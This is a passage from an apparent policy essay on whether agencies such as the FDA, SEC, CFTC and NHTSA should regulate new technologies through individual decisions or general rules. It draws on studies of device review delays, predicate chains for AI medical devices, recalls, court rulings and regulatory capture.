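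The example so far assumes that the agency learns nothing from one case to the next. Suppose instead that the first decision costs $1 million but settles so much that each later one costs only $120,000. The rule would not pay for itself until the 106th application. Precedent can therefore settle many of the questions a rule would, but the first applicant bears most of the expense and its competitors benefit for free.

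These sums leave out some effects. Kaplow points out that companies are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A maker that knows about a 98 percent test will design for it, but one that has to guess may build the wrong product. In favor of case decisions, Givati argues that they use facts the agency lacks. Each company knows its own circumstances and can predict how the agency will judge them, so the policy fits different companies better than one broad rule would.

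### What the first applicant pays

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured how much longer pioneers wait for an FDA decision. A journal later published the study as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The sample was 847 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from premarket applications filed between 1977 and 2007. They fell into 249 product codes, which the FDA uses to group devices by design and function. Silicone breast implants, for example, have their own code. For each device, Stern recorded the months from application to decision and its order within its code. The analysis controlled for the company, the medical specialty, the year, the company's earlier approvals and whether the FDA had given the device priority.

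The first device in a product code spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer under review than the first one submitted after it was approved. Stern found the opposite pattern among 693 drugs, where reviews grew about 2 percent longer with each later place in line. The FDA tells drug companies in detail what to submit and normally expects three phases of trials. Device makers can offer many kinds of trial and often learn what the FDA wants only when it asks for more.

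Stern estimated the cost of the delay in two ways. The first used a survey that had put the average cost of bringing a high-risk device to market at $94 million. At an annual cost of capital of 11.5 percent, tying up that money for another 7.2 months costs about $6.7 million, or 7 percent of the total. The second estimate, a loss of about 8 percent of a device's lifetime revenue, is less reliable. It relies on the share of 2013 revenue, 38 percent, that Medtronic, a large device maker, earned from products less than three years old. That is not the same as the share of lifetime revenue that a typical product earns in its first three years.

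Reviewers might have needed time to understand an unfamiliar technology, or they might have understood it but not decided what evidence to require. Stern could separate these explanations because the FDA sometimes creates a new product code for a familiar technology. Implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, had been on the market for over a decade when the FDA began putting redesigned ones under new codes in 1997. Stern sorted the heart devices into eight families, such as pacemakers, stents and replacement valves. When Stern controlled for whether a device was also first in its family, being first in a code still added 5.3 to 7.2 months. Being first in a family had no clear effect of its own.

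Stern concludes that technical novelty explains little of the delay. The result for product codes is solid, but the one for novelty is weak because it rests on only eight first members, one from each family. Being first in a family was estimated to shorten review by about one month, with a margin of error of roughly 11 months either way, so novelty could easily have a large effect.

Stern studied the effect of uncertainty about what the agency wanted, using four guidance documents that the FDA issued between 2008 and 2010 for nine categories of heart device. One covered stents that release a drug to keep an artery open. The first company applied in 2002, but the FDA didn't publish its criteria until 2008, after it had received applications for five such stents and cleared four. Average review times for these stents fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Stern also compared all the devices covered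 by the guidance with similar heart devices that had none, and estimated that guidance cut reviews by 6.1 months, or about 41 percent.

Only 15 devices in these groups came after the guidance. The FDA also chose when to write it and may have waited until reviewers felt confident, in which case reviews would have become faster anyway. The result also does not mean that the FDA could have saved six months by publishing criteria for stents in 2002, before it had reviewed any.

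Stern found that the delay fell almost entirely on the first applicant, and that reviews did not keep getting faster with the third, fourth or fifth. If guidance then cut another six months, earlier approvals had left a good deal unexplained. This is closer to the version of the example in which every case costs $250,000 than to the one in which precedent serves almost as well as a rule.

Stern also found that small private companies made up 7 to 17 percent of pioneers and 14 to 23 percent of followers, depending on the definition. The difference is statistically weak, but it fits what makers of generative medical software now say about being reluctant to go first.

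The study covers only premarket approval, so it does not measure delays for the many software products that enter through De Novo classification or a 510(k). It leaves out devices that companies abandoned and the years companies spent planning trials before applying. It also includes no case in which the FDA wrote a general rule first, so it can compare early cases with later ones but cannot compare deciding case by case with writing rules.

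Time spent under review can produce useful information. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared European and US device regulation and found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter US requirements.

### Relaxing review of familiar devices

Case-by-case review can also continue long after an agency has learned most of what it needs. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its requirements for established device types. In 12 instances, the FDA moved a type from class III to class II on its own initiative, so makers could usually file a 510(k) instead of seeking premarket approval. In a survey Rogers cites, meeting FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for premarket approval and $24 million for a 510(k). The FDA also moved dozens of low-risk types, such as ventilator tubing,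 from class II to class I, where makers generally only have to register. Rogers compared the reclassified types with similar ones whose class did not change, before and after each move.

After devices moved from class III to class II, patent filings and new device submissions rose by at least 140 percent, and by more than 300 percent in some comparisons. The number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600 percent, from a low base of about one per device type every ten years. The companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions most. Moves to class I had smaller effects on innovation, but the prices of medical procedures using the devices fell by 32 percent.

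Rogers found no consistent change in safety after moves to class II, though the preferred estimate suggests that hospitalizations may have risen. After moves to class I, reported hospitalizations fell by more than 60 percent. Rogers attributes this mainly to lawsuits. At the time, makers of class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA requirements, but makers of class I devices could not. Safety improved most at large companies, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. It did not improve after a 2015 round of changes to devices whose makers already lacked the compliance defense. If Rogers is right, moving devices to class I shifted some case-by-case judgment from the FDA to the courts rather than ending it.

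The direction of the effects on innovation and entry is more certain than their size. Rogers's 2023 draft of *Regulating the Innovators* reported a tenfold rise in new entrants after moves to class II and a tenfold improvement in patent quality after moves to class I. The 2025 version replaces the second figure with an 87 percent rise in citations, which is not statistically significant in the preferred comparison. The FDA also moved device types it already considered safer than others in their class, so the results do not apply to devices in general. Rogers estimates that, to avoid reducing safety, a device type should be in use for about 30 years before it moves to class II and about 63 years before it moves to class I. Stroke-alert software, which the FDA first authorized in 2018, is decades short of both thresholds.

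Deciding case by case can delay a general decision for years. In an example from Rogers's work, the FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses to class II in 1994, after working on the change for about ten years. Much of the evidence it needed was in individual companies' confidential applications, so officials could not openly use what they had learned from years of cases.

### How long the general rules took

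The table roughly compares waiting times for medical software, algorithmic trading and self-driving cars. It counts acts of Congress as binding rules and measures the last column from the agency's first response.

| Subject | First serious incident or product | First agency response | First binding general rule | Years to response | Years from response to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which medical software is a device | Mid-1980s: Therac-25 overdoses | 1987: draft policy | December 2016: 21st Century Cures Act | About 2 | 29 |
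| Stroke-alert software | September 2017: ContaCT application | February 2018: De Novo decision | January 2020: device type added to federal regulations | 0.4 | 2 |
| Planned updates to medical software | 2020: first change control plans | April 2019: discussion paper | December 2022: Congress authorizes the plans | Response came first | 4 |
| Brokers' trading controls | May 2010: Flash Crash | January 2010: SEC proposal | November 2010: market access rule | Response came first | 0.8 |
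| Automated futures trading | May 2010: Flash Crash | 2010: joint staff report | December 2020: Risk Principles, for exchanges only | Under 1 | 10 |
| Driver assistance | May 2016: fatal Autopilot crash | September 2016: enforcement bulletin | None | 0.3 | More than 10 so far |
| Driverless cars | November 2015: Google's inquiry | February 2016: letter to Google | 2022: crash protection; none on how the cars drive | 0.3 | 6 for crash protection; more than 10 so far for driving |

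The agencies responded within about two years every time, and twice they acted before the event in the second column. The wait for a binding rule ranged from ten months to 29 years, so a fast first response did not mean that a rule would soon follow. NHTSA answered Google in three months, but more than ten years later it still has no standard for how well a driverless car must drive.

Comparing the dates requires care because some rules settled more than others. The Cures Act distinguished between kinds of software, while the 2022 statute permitted change control plans without specifying how good an updated product must be.

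### Did the cases delay the rules?

Rules mostly did not come sooner where agencies decided fewer cases, as they should have if case decisions delayed rules. The CFTC brought spoofing cases but had no comparable run of cases about firms' testing and order limits, and its general rule on automated trading still took ten years. The industry opposed the rule, and then the commission's membership changed. For stroke-alert software, a decision on one application became the rule. For planned updates, the FDA agreed to individual plans two years before Congress authorized them, so officials and companies had working examples when the law changed.

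NHTSA's case-by-case decisions on driver assistance mostly filled a gap left by the lack of a rule. Tesla's first large Autopilot recall came in December 2023, more than seven years after the fatal Florida crash, so recalls cannot explain why NHTSA wrote no rule on driver assistance before then. NHTSA has written fewer rules on other vehicle subjects too, and it has had no agreed way to measure good driving. Since 2023, recalls may have reduced the pressure for a rule by fixing the worst problems as they appeared, but they also give NHTSA evidence it would need to write one.

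The FDA's draft policy on software left the main question open for eighteen years. This is the strongest evidence of delay, but the policy was guidance rather than a decision on a case. Contact lenses are a better example of case-by-case decisions causing delay, because the confidentiality of each application slowed the general decision.

This test is weak because it covers only seven subjects. Agencies also tend to decide case by case when rules are hard to write, so the same difficulty can produce both many cases and a late rule. The histories give little reason to think that agencies would have written rules much sooner if they had refused to decide cases. There would probably have been neither rules nor decisions in the meantime.

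### Is rulemaking too slow to use?

One argument against US rulemaking is that it is slow. Congressional auditors found that sixteen rules took about four years on average. The CFTC did worse, withdrawing its detailed proposal on automated trading more than four years after publishing it. In the worked example, if a technology lasts six years, a four-year delay triples the number of applications a year needed to justify a rule.

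The SEC took only ten months to go from proposal to final rule on market access, with full notice and comment. It could move quickly because it banned one dangerous practice outright and otherwise required "reasonably designed" controls. In Kaplow's terms, most of the rule was a standard. The SEC later spent the time it had saved in drafting on settlements, and brokers had to wait until 2016 to see how it would treat Merrill Lynch's oversized limits. The CFTC tried to settle more of the detail at the start, but after seven years it also settled on the words "reasonably designed."

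Europe's experience also suggests that the delay is not unique to American procedure. The EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading took effect in January 2018, almost eight years after the Flash Crash. The SEC's settlements took about six years from the 2010 rule to address some of the same issues, and they still set no cap on order size for all brokers. Deciding cases gave US brokers partial answers earlier, but it did not clearly produce a full set of requirements sooner.

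Other instruments can also be slow. The FDA took 20 months to finalize its draft guidance on change control plans. Finished rules do not always last, as the FCC's reversals on internet access showed.

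## Are the resulting decisions consistent, and do they hold up in court?

An early decision helps the next company only if the agency will decide the next case the same way and a court will let the decision stand. Agencies can be inconsistent in several ways. One company may have to supply more evidence than another with a similar product. An agency may follow its precedents but allow a small difference each time, until the newest product has little in common with the oldest. New leaders may also reverse the policy. Researchers have measured unequal treatment and gradual drift best for medical devices that use AI, because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears.

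### Uneven evidence for similar devices

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public record of 903 AI devices. About half of the makers reported a study of how the device performed in clinical use, and a quarter said they had not done one. For the rest, the record doesn't show whether a study was done.

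The studies also varied. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a sample size for fewer than half of 691 devices. The median sample was 300, and the middle half ranged from 135 to 700. Only six of the devices had a randomized trial. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 devices the FDA authorized in 2024. Twenty-nine percent of the summaries gave both the share of sick patients the device caught and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. Only 15.5 percent gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests.

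These gaps do not prove that the FDA treated similar applicants differently, because the summaries leave out much of the confidential file, and a program that measures a heart chamber may need less evidence than one that looks for cancer. But later applicants cannot read the confidential files, so they have to infer the FDA's criteria from an incomplete public record.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tested whether thin evidence leads to worse products by matching 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared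 by comparison with a predicate. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after controlling for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded companies as for others. Public companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Public companies may also sell more complicated equipment or be better at finding and reporting faults, and the study cannot rule out either explanation.

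A later study makes the link with clinical evidence look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for devices with one. But the rate also differed between products that combined software with hardware (12.1 percent) and software alone (2.1 percent), and Lee and colleagues had not controlled for this. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device with hardware was 4.9 percent without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Their model may understate the effect of poor testing, because it also adjusted for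 problems that users reported after sale, some of which poor testing could have caused.

Recalls are also a doubtful measure of how well an agency reviews products. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices of all kinds and found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of those cleared through a 510(k). This is probably because the FDA reserves the stricter process for riskier devices. Many recalls of AI devices also have nothing to do with AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI component.

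### How small steps add up

Suppose the FDA clears a breathing pad that catches 97 percent of pauses in breathing. It then lets each new pad be up to two percentage points worse than its predicate, because so small a difference hardly matters to a sleeper. After *k* generations, the catch rate could be as low as 97 − 2*k* percent. The seventh generation could miss 17 pauses in 100, while the original missed 3. No reviewer would have called those two pads equivalent, but reviewers only had to compare each new pad with its predicate.

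Seven generations is realistic for a chain of predicates. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, back through their predicates. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over an average of seven generations. AI devices have shorter histories, but their chains are growing quickly. Almarie and colleagues found that the median predicate cited in 2024 had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain reaches seven generations in about 15 years.

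Researchers call this kind of drift predicate creep. According to *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, it contributed to well-known failures such as metal-on-metal hip implants. The changes are often in materials, power sources or the part of the body a device is for, so drift may not show up as a falling score.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the chains of predicates behind 98 programs that help doctors read medical images. One chain began with QuantX, which helps diagnose breast lesions. Koios DS came next and assessed breast lesions using ultrasound. EchoGo Pro, which cited Koios DS as its predicate, also reads ultrasound images but looks for coronary artery disease. The chain moved from breast cancer to heart disease in two steps, even though each program shared something with the one before.

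Another chain began with OsteoDetect, the wrist-fracture program. Its successor, Transpara, looks for breast lesions on mammograms. Transpara became the usual predicate for later breast programs and an ancestor of a program for prostate cancer.

Youssef and colleagues found mismatches only among the 25 programs descended from QuantX and OsteoDetect. The other 73 included 67 triage programs, all descended from the stroke software ContaCT. Fewer than half of these 67 analyze brain scans, but all of them still alert clinicians to urgent scans, which is the job the FDA used to define ContaCT's device type. Whether a chain has drifted therefore depends partly on whether one compares the organs the programs examine or the jobs they do.

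The FDA can also partly defend the other chains. Its special controls require each maker to test its own product, so nobody assumed that a program good at finding fractures would be good at finding tumors. But it is hard to say what "as effective as the predicate" means when one program finds broken wrists and the other finds breast cancer.

Faults may also pass down the chain. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research in which 4.3 percent of devices cleared through a 510(k) relied on a predicate that was under recall at the time. Devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. An agency could limit drift by comparing each new product with both the first and the latest in the chain.

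### Do precedents converge?

Inconsistency would matter less if a series of decisions eventually settled on a good rule. Judges have made law case by case for centuries, and Gennaioli and Shleifer's *The Evolution of Common Law* models when this leads to good rules.

In their example, an unleashed dog bites somebody, and the court must decide whether the owner was careless. Two facts matter, each scored from 0 to 1: how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place was. Ideally, the owner pays whenever the scores add up to at least 1. The first appeal raises only the dog's aggression, so the judge sets a cutoff, *A*, and makes owners pay if their dog's aggression score is above it. If every combination of aggression and crowding is equally common, this rule gives the wrong result in ½*A*² + ½(1 − *A*)² of cases. The best cutoff is ½, which still gives the wrong result in a quarter of cases.

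A later judge must respect that cutoff but can distinguish a new case, which means keeping the precedent and adding a fact it ignored. The judge might make the owner of a gentle dog pay if crowding is above ¾, and excuse the owner of a fierce one if crowding is below ¼. Errors then fall to an eighth of cases. The judges in the model are biased toward owners or victims and may set cutoffs to suit their side. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that these biases cancel out on average while the benefit of the extra fact remains, so the law tends to improve, though it reaches the ideal rule only under very unlikely conditions.

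In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) looked for convergence in 461 rulings by US state appeals courts between 1970 and 2005 on the economic loss rule in construction. Under this rule, the owner of a house with badly fitted windows cannot sue the builder for negligence to recover the cost of refitting them and has to rely on a contract. But the owner can sue for negligence if rain comes in and ruins the furniture.

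Nearly all states accept a few exceptions to the rule, such as fraud. Niblett and colleagues tracked the other exceptions, which some courts adopted and others rejected. The share of cases decided on these grounds fell to about a tenth by the mid-1990s, then rose again. They note that if they had done the study ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. By the end of the period, Colorado courts let homeowners sue careless builders in circumstances where courts in neighboring Utah did not. Changes in what plaintiffs claimed explain part of the later rise, but new technology does not, because building methods had hardly changed.

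This is only one rule, on a subject where lawyers disagree, so courts may have reached more agreement in other areas of law. Agencies also differ from state courts. The FDA has a single head who can settle a disagreement between two reviewers, while no court can make Colorado and Utah agree about their own state law. An agency can also end an argument by writing a rule. But appeals courts hear both sides and publish their reasons, whereas an FDA file is mostly confidential and the SEC negotiates the wording of a settlement with the one firm it has accused. Agencies should therefore be more consistent than state courts at any one time, but they can change course more easily.

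### When the policy changes

*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) also models courts that replace precedents instead of adding to them. The resulting rules were unstable and rarely became efficient, because each new judge could undo the last one's work. New agency leaders can similarly undo their predecessors' work, as they did at the CFTC on automated trading and at the FCC on internet access.

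Guidance is even easier to reverse than a rule, and reversals may do harm even though guidance is not legally binding. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, Parrillo (2019) interviewed 135 officials, industry lawyers, executives and campaigners across eight fields of regulation. Many companies felt they had no practical choice but to follow guidance, although officials had seldom set out to coerce them.

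Parrillo traces the pressure to follow an agency's advice to four sources. A company that needs the agency's approval will do whatever seems likely to get it. A company that officials inspect constantly is bound to break some rule eventually, so it tries to earn their trust in advance. Many companies also employ compliance officers, whose careers depend on good relations with the agency. A company may also fear the cost of an enforcement case even if it expects to win. A medical device maker feels the need for approval most strongly, while a carmaker has more freedom to ignore NHTSA's advice until an investigation seems likely.

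Companies are not always unhappy with this. *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance* (Rubin 2022), a review of Parrillo's study, emphasizes that companies mainly want clarity. One person told Parrillo, "Tell [me] what I can do and what I can't do," and promised to devise a business model within those limits.

An agency is supposed to consider requests to depart from its guidance, but an exception for one company annoys its competitors and invites more requests. Parrillo recommends "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each exception in writing and offers it to everyone in the same position. The explanations accumulate as precedents, so guidance comes to work like case law. Doing this properly takes staff time, and many agencies require approval from senior officials who have little time.

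If companies treat guidance as binding, replacing it overnight is much like changing a rule without consulting anyone. A developer that added treatment options to its software to satisfy the FDA's 2022 guidance could have found in January 2026 that it had wasted the effort. Patients are in a weaker position than companies when guidance becomes looser, because a company can ask for an exception but a patient cannot ask the FDA to keep applying the earlier policy.

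### The argument over regulation by enforcement

Companies object most when they learn of a new policy from a lawsuit. *Regulation by Enforcement*, a law review article, examines this complaint with cryptocurrency as its main example. By mid-2023 the SEC had brought roughly 140 enforcement actions involving crypto but proposed only a few rules on parts of the subject.

The article gives several reasons why an agency might prefer suing to writing a rule. A case takes fewer steps than a rule, can stop misconduct before it does more damage, and shows the public that the agency is doing its job. Sometimes the agency has no alternative, because Congress has not clearly given it power to write the rule. An agency may also have less respectable motives, such as avoiding public comment or extending its jurisdiction.

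Critics argue that policy made through enforcement is less well informed, since outsiders contribute little and the agency studies only the companies it has chosen to accuse. It can also be inconsistent, because the agency may sue one firm while its competitors continue as before. And the agency may lose more than the case if a judge decides that it never had the authority it claimed. Defenders answer that the critics often just dislike the law itself. According to *Regulation by Enforcement*, courts have not said whether an agency may sue specifically to avoid the safeguards of rulemaking.

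The complaint is stronger in crypto than in algorithmic trading, where brokers such as Knight Capital at least had a published rule. Coinbase, a large crypto exchange, asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating without registration and formally refused its request that December. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal, but did not order it to write rules. The next month, under new leadership, the SEC dropped the lawsuit, abandoning a policy that the industry had spent years trying to infer from the agency's cases.

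### What the courts now allow

Since the 1947 *Chenery* decision, agencies have been free to make policy through individual cases, but courts limit how they do it, partly by requiring fair notice. A company must be able to know that its conduct is unlawful before the government punishes it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out the FCC's findings that broadcasts with brief swearing or nudity were indecent, because the agency had adopted its stricter policy only after they aired.

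Fair notice offers less protection when the statute is broad. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company over its weak security. Wyndham objected that the FTC had never issued rules on the subject. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the company was entitled only to fair warning that its conduct could break the statute, which bans unfair business practices. The trader Michael Coscia lost a similar argument about spoofing two years later.

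For forty years, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what the law means. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas followed this approach when it struck down an FDA rule that treated tests as medical devices even when laboratories developed them for their own use.

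The ruling affects open-ended statutes less than it may seem to. The Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave a choice to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge would decide independently whether a program that gives doctors one recommendation is a device, but the FDA would keep much more freedom to decide how much evidence amounts to "reasonable assurance" that the program is safe, provided it gave good reasons.

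In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the SEC had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that a defendant facing such a penalty has a right to a jury, so the SEC must go to a federal court. The Court relied on the resemblance between securities fraud and the much older common-law claim of fraud. It did not decide whether a firm accused of weak trading controls, a charge with no obvious common-law equivalent, has the same right.

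*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) dealt with shifting criteria. The law lets the FDA authorize a new tobacco product only if selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids said that the FDA had issued guidance on the evidence it wanted, then refused their applications for lacking something else. A lower court agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside. An agency that changes its position must show that it knows it is doing so, give good reasons, and consider how far people relied on the old policy. The Court found that the FDA had mostly not changed its position, because its guidance had never committed it to accepting particular kinds of study. The FDA had also described plans to keep the products away from young people as critical, then refused the applications without reviewing those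 plans. The Court sent the question of whether that error mattered back to the lower court.

Agencies have an incentive to keep their guidance vague, even though applicants most need it to be definite. The vaguer the FDA's guidance is, the harder it is for an applicant to prove later that the FDA departed from it.

| Instrument | What the recent rulings weaken | What they leave alone |
|---|---|---|
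| Rulemaking | Rules that depend on the agency's own reading of an unclear statute | Choices that Congress clearly left to the agency |
| Premarket review | Refusals that depart from earlier guidance without explanation | Working out criteria while deciding applications |
| Guidance and interpretive letters | Unexplained reversals, if they affect a later decision | Issuing or replacing guidance without public comment |
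| Enforcement | Penalties for securities fraud imposed by the agency's own judges | Settlements and lawsuits in federal court |
| Information orders | Little directly | Demands for data that the statute clearly authorizes |

Policymaking through adjudication could still face a more direct challenge, since the appeals court that ruled against the labor board in March 2026 objected to the method itself. For now, the rulings constrain formal rules and in-house trials most, and both produce a public record. An agency that wants to avoid judges therefore has more reason to rely on settlements and informal guidance, where outsiders have the least say.

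## Do the regulated companies end up shaping the criteria?

Companies take part in every application, settlement and private meeting that concerns them, while patients, investors and pedestrians mostly do not. The companies are therefore bound to influence the criteria. That influence counts as capture only when it steers regulation, by intent or by habit of mind, toward the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's.

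### Telling capture from dependence

Even an agency that does its job well depends on companies for information. For example, only the maker of a pad that monitors sleepers' breathing knows how often the pad missed a pause in testing. If officials check the maker's figures and then set a minimum detection rate that protects sleepers, the maker has influenced the criterion without capturing the agency. Capture would be a better explanation if the maker had pressed for a lower rate and officials had agreed despite their own evidence that a higher one would save lives at little cost.

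Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Evidence that the industry benefited is not sufficient. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the federal commission that regulated railroads, because such a commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this letter, which scholars have often quoted as proof of capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

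Carpenter and Moss's definition is narrower than the one above because it requires intent. James Kwak, a contributor to their book, uses the term "cultural capture" for the process by which officials come to think like the people they regulate. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if companies set out to bring it about. Requiring intent protects agencies from loose accusations, but the public is no better off when officials absorb an industry's assumptions without anyone planning it.

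Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree, and that a partly captured agency may still do more good than no agency. Capture sometimes leads to stricter rules that keep out competitors. In what they call corrosive capture, companies instead get rules weakened or left unenforced.

The CFTC's retreat from its detailed rule on automated trading shows how hard it is to prove capture. Trading firms fought the rule, especially its source-code provision, and the CFTC moved toward their position, but its membership had also changed. The CFTC could have retreated because of capture or because it changed its mind about what the public needed.

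### How individual cases give companies influence

When companies need permission to sell, they choose which case the regulator considers first. The FDA, for example, created a device type based on the task that Viz.ai's stroke software performed. When companies don't need permission, the agency chooses whom to investigate, but the company can often prevent a court ruling, and so avoid a bad precedent, by recalling its product, as Tesla did, or by settling, as Knight Capital did.

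Companies supply most of the evidence, and they may leave out the most important facts, as Cruise did in its first crash reports to NHTSA. Some companies get to know officials better than others do, and the nine companies in the FDA's Precertification pilot had that opportunity. Companies can also hire the officials who made earlier decisions.

Rulemaking gives outsiders a better chance to take part, although businesses are influential there too. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. They found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through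 comments alone.

The study measured what people sent to officials but did not measure what officials believed. Tran and colleagues also review research by Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, disproportionately influence final rules. Researchers can study this influence because agencies publish the comments, but they seldom have a comparable record of the conversations behind a settlement or a device clearance.

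### Why a neutral agency may favor familiar companies

The economist George Stigler argued in the 1970s that researchers should deduce a regulation's real purpose from who benefits from it. On that view, faster approvals for large companies are a sign of capture. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows mathematically that an agency could approve large companies faster without doing them any favors.

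The agency in Carpenter's model wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe. It does not know how dangerous a new product is, but each month of review gives it more evidence, all of it noisy. Delay angers patients who want the product, but approving a dangerous product damages the agency's reputation, and a later recall does not repair it. The agency therefore waits, even when a product already looks acceptable, until its estimate of the danger is below the acceptable level by some margin. The margin shrinks as the agency grows more certain.

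Suppose the agency's initial estimate has variance *s*, a measure of its uncertainty, and one month's evidence has variance *σ*². After *t* months, the variance of its estimate is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²).

A company that has applied many times starts with a smaller *s*, because officials already know how carefully it works.

For example, two companies might make breathing pads, one new to the agency and the other familiar to it. The agency will accept up to 5.5 serious injuries a year per 10,000 users. It expects 5 from either pad, and the test results also average 5. But it is less sure about the newcomer, so *s* is 4 for the newcomer and 1 for the familiar company. Let *σ*² be 4 for both. Carpenter derives the margin from the value of waiting, but this example uses a simpler rule, which is to approve a pad once the estimate is one standard deviation below the limit. The agency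 therefore approves each pad when the standard deviation of its estimate falls to 0.5, a variance of 0.25. That takes 12 months for the familiar company and 15 for the newcomer.

The two pads are equally safe, and the agency applied the same test to both. Even if the familiar company had a slightly worse record, which led the agency to expect 5.1 injuries instead of 5, it would win approval during the fourteenth month, still ahead of the newcomer. Delay also hurts small companies more, since a start-up may run out of money during a three-month wait that a large firm would hardly notice.

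Carpenter predicts a separate advantage for the first drug that treats a disease, because patients with no treatment press hardest for approval and the pressure eases once they have one. Stern's review times fit this prediction for drugs but not for high-risk devices, probably because unsettled criteria delayed the first devices of their kind more than any pressure from patients sped them up.

Some tests for capture follow from the model. If familiarity explains the advantage of large companies, that advantage should shrink or disappear when researchers compare companies with equal numbers of past applications. Under the model, a company's safety record should also affect how long it waits, and the first product for a disease should gain most when patients, rather than producers, are well organized.

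The first of these tests is not decisive, because controlling for experience could hide favoritism as well as familiarity. A company with many past applications has also had many meetings with officials. It may also have become better at writing applications. Inexperienced companies gained when the FDA relaxed its requirements, and Rogers infers from this that knowledge of the process stays with the companies that acquire it. Faster approval for large companies is therefore weak evidence of capture, but it still puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

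### From vehicle standards to recalls

NHTSA's history is similarly hard to interpret. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the agency, which Congress created to make carmakers adopt safer designs, turned during the 1970s from writing standards to seeking recalls. Their 2017 article, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, traces NHTSA's later move toward cooperation with the industry. In 2016, for example, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new cars by 2022.

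Carmakers had reasons to welcome both changes. A recall corrects a fault in an existing design but rarely forces a company to adopt new technology, and carmakers that negotiate an agreement can influence its timetable. But Mashaw and Harfst put much of the blame for the turn to recalls on the courts, which demanded elaborate justification for new standards while readily supporting recalls. An agency that wanted to save lives could therefore have turned to recalls too.

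Carmakers helped cause the shift by challenging standards in court, which shows some of the intent that Carpenter and Moss look for. But they had to persuade judges in public, and the judges were not necessarily serving the industry. The voluntary agreement is harder to assess, because the answer depends on what rule NHTSA could have completed in the same period. The agreement may have brought automatic braking to drivers sooner than a rule would have, or it may have let carmakers meet a weaker requirement.

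### Officials who leave for industry

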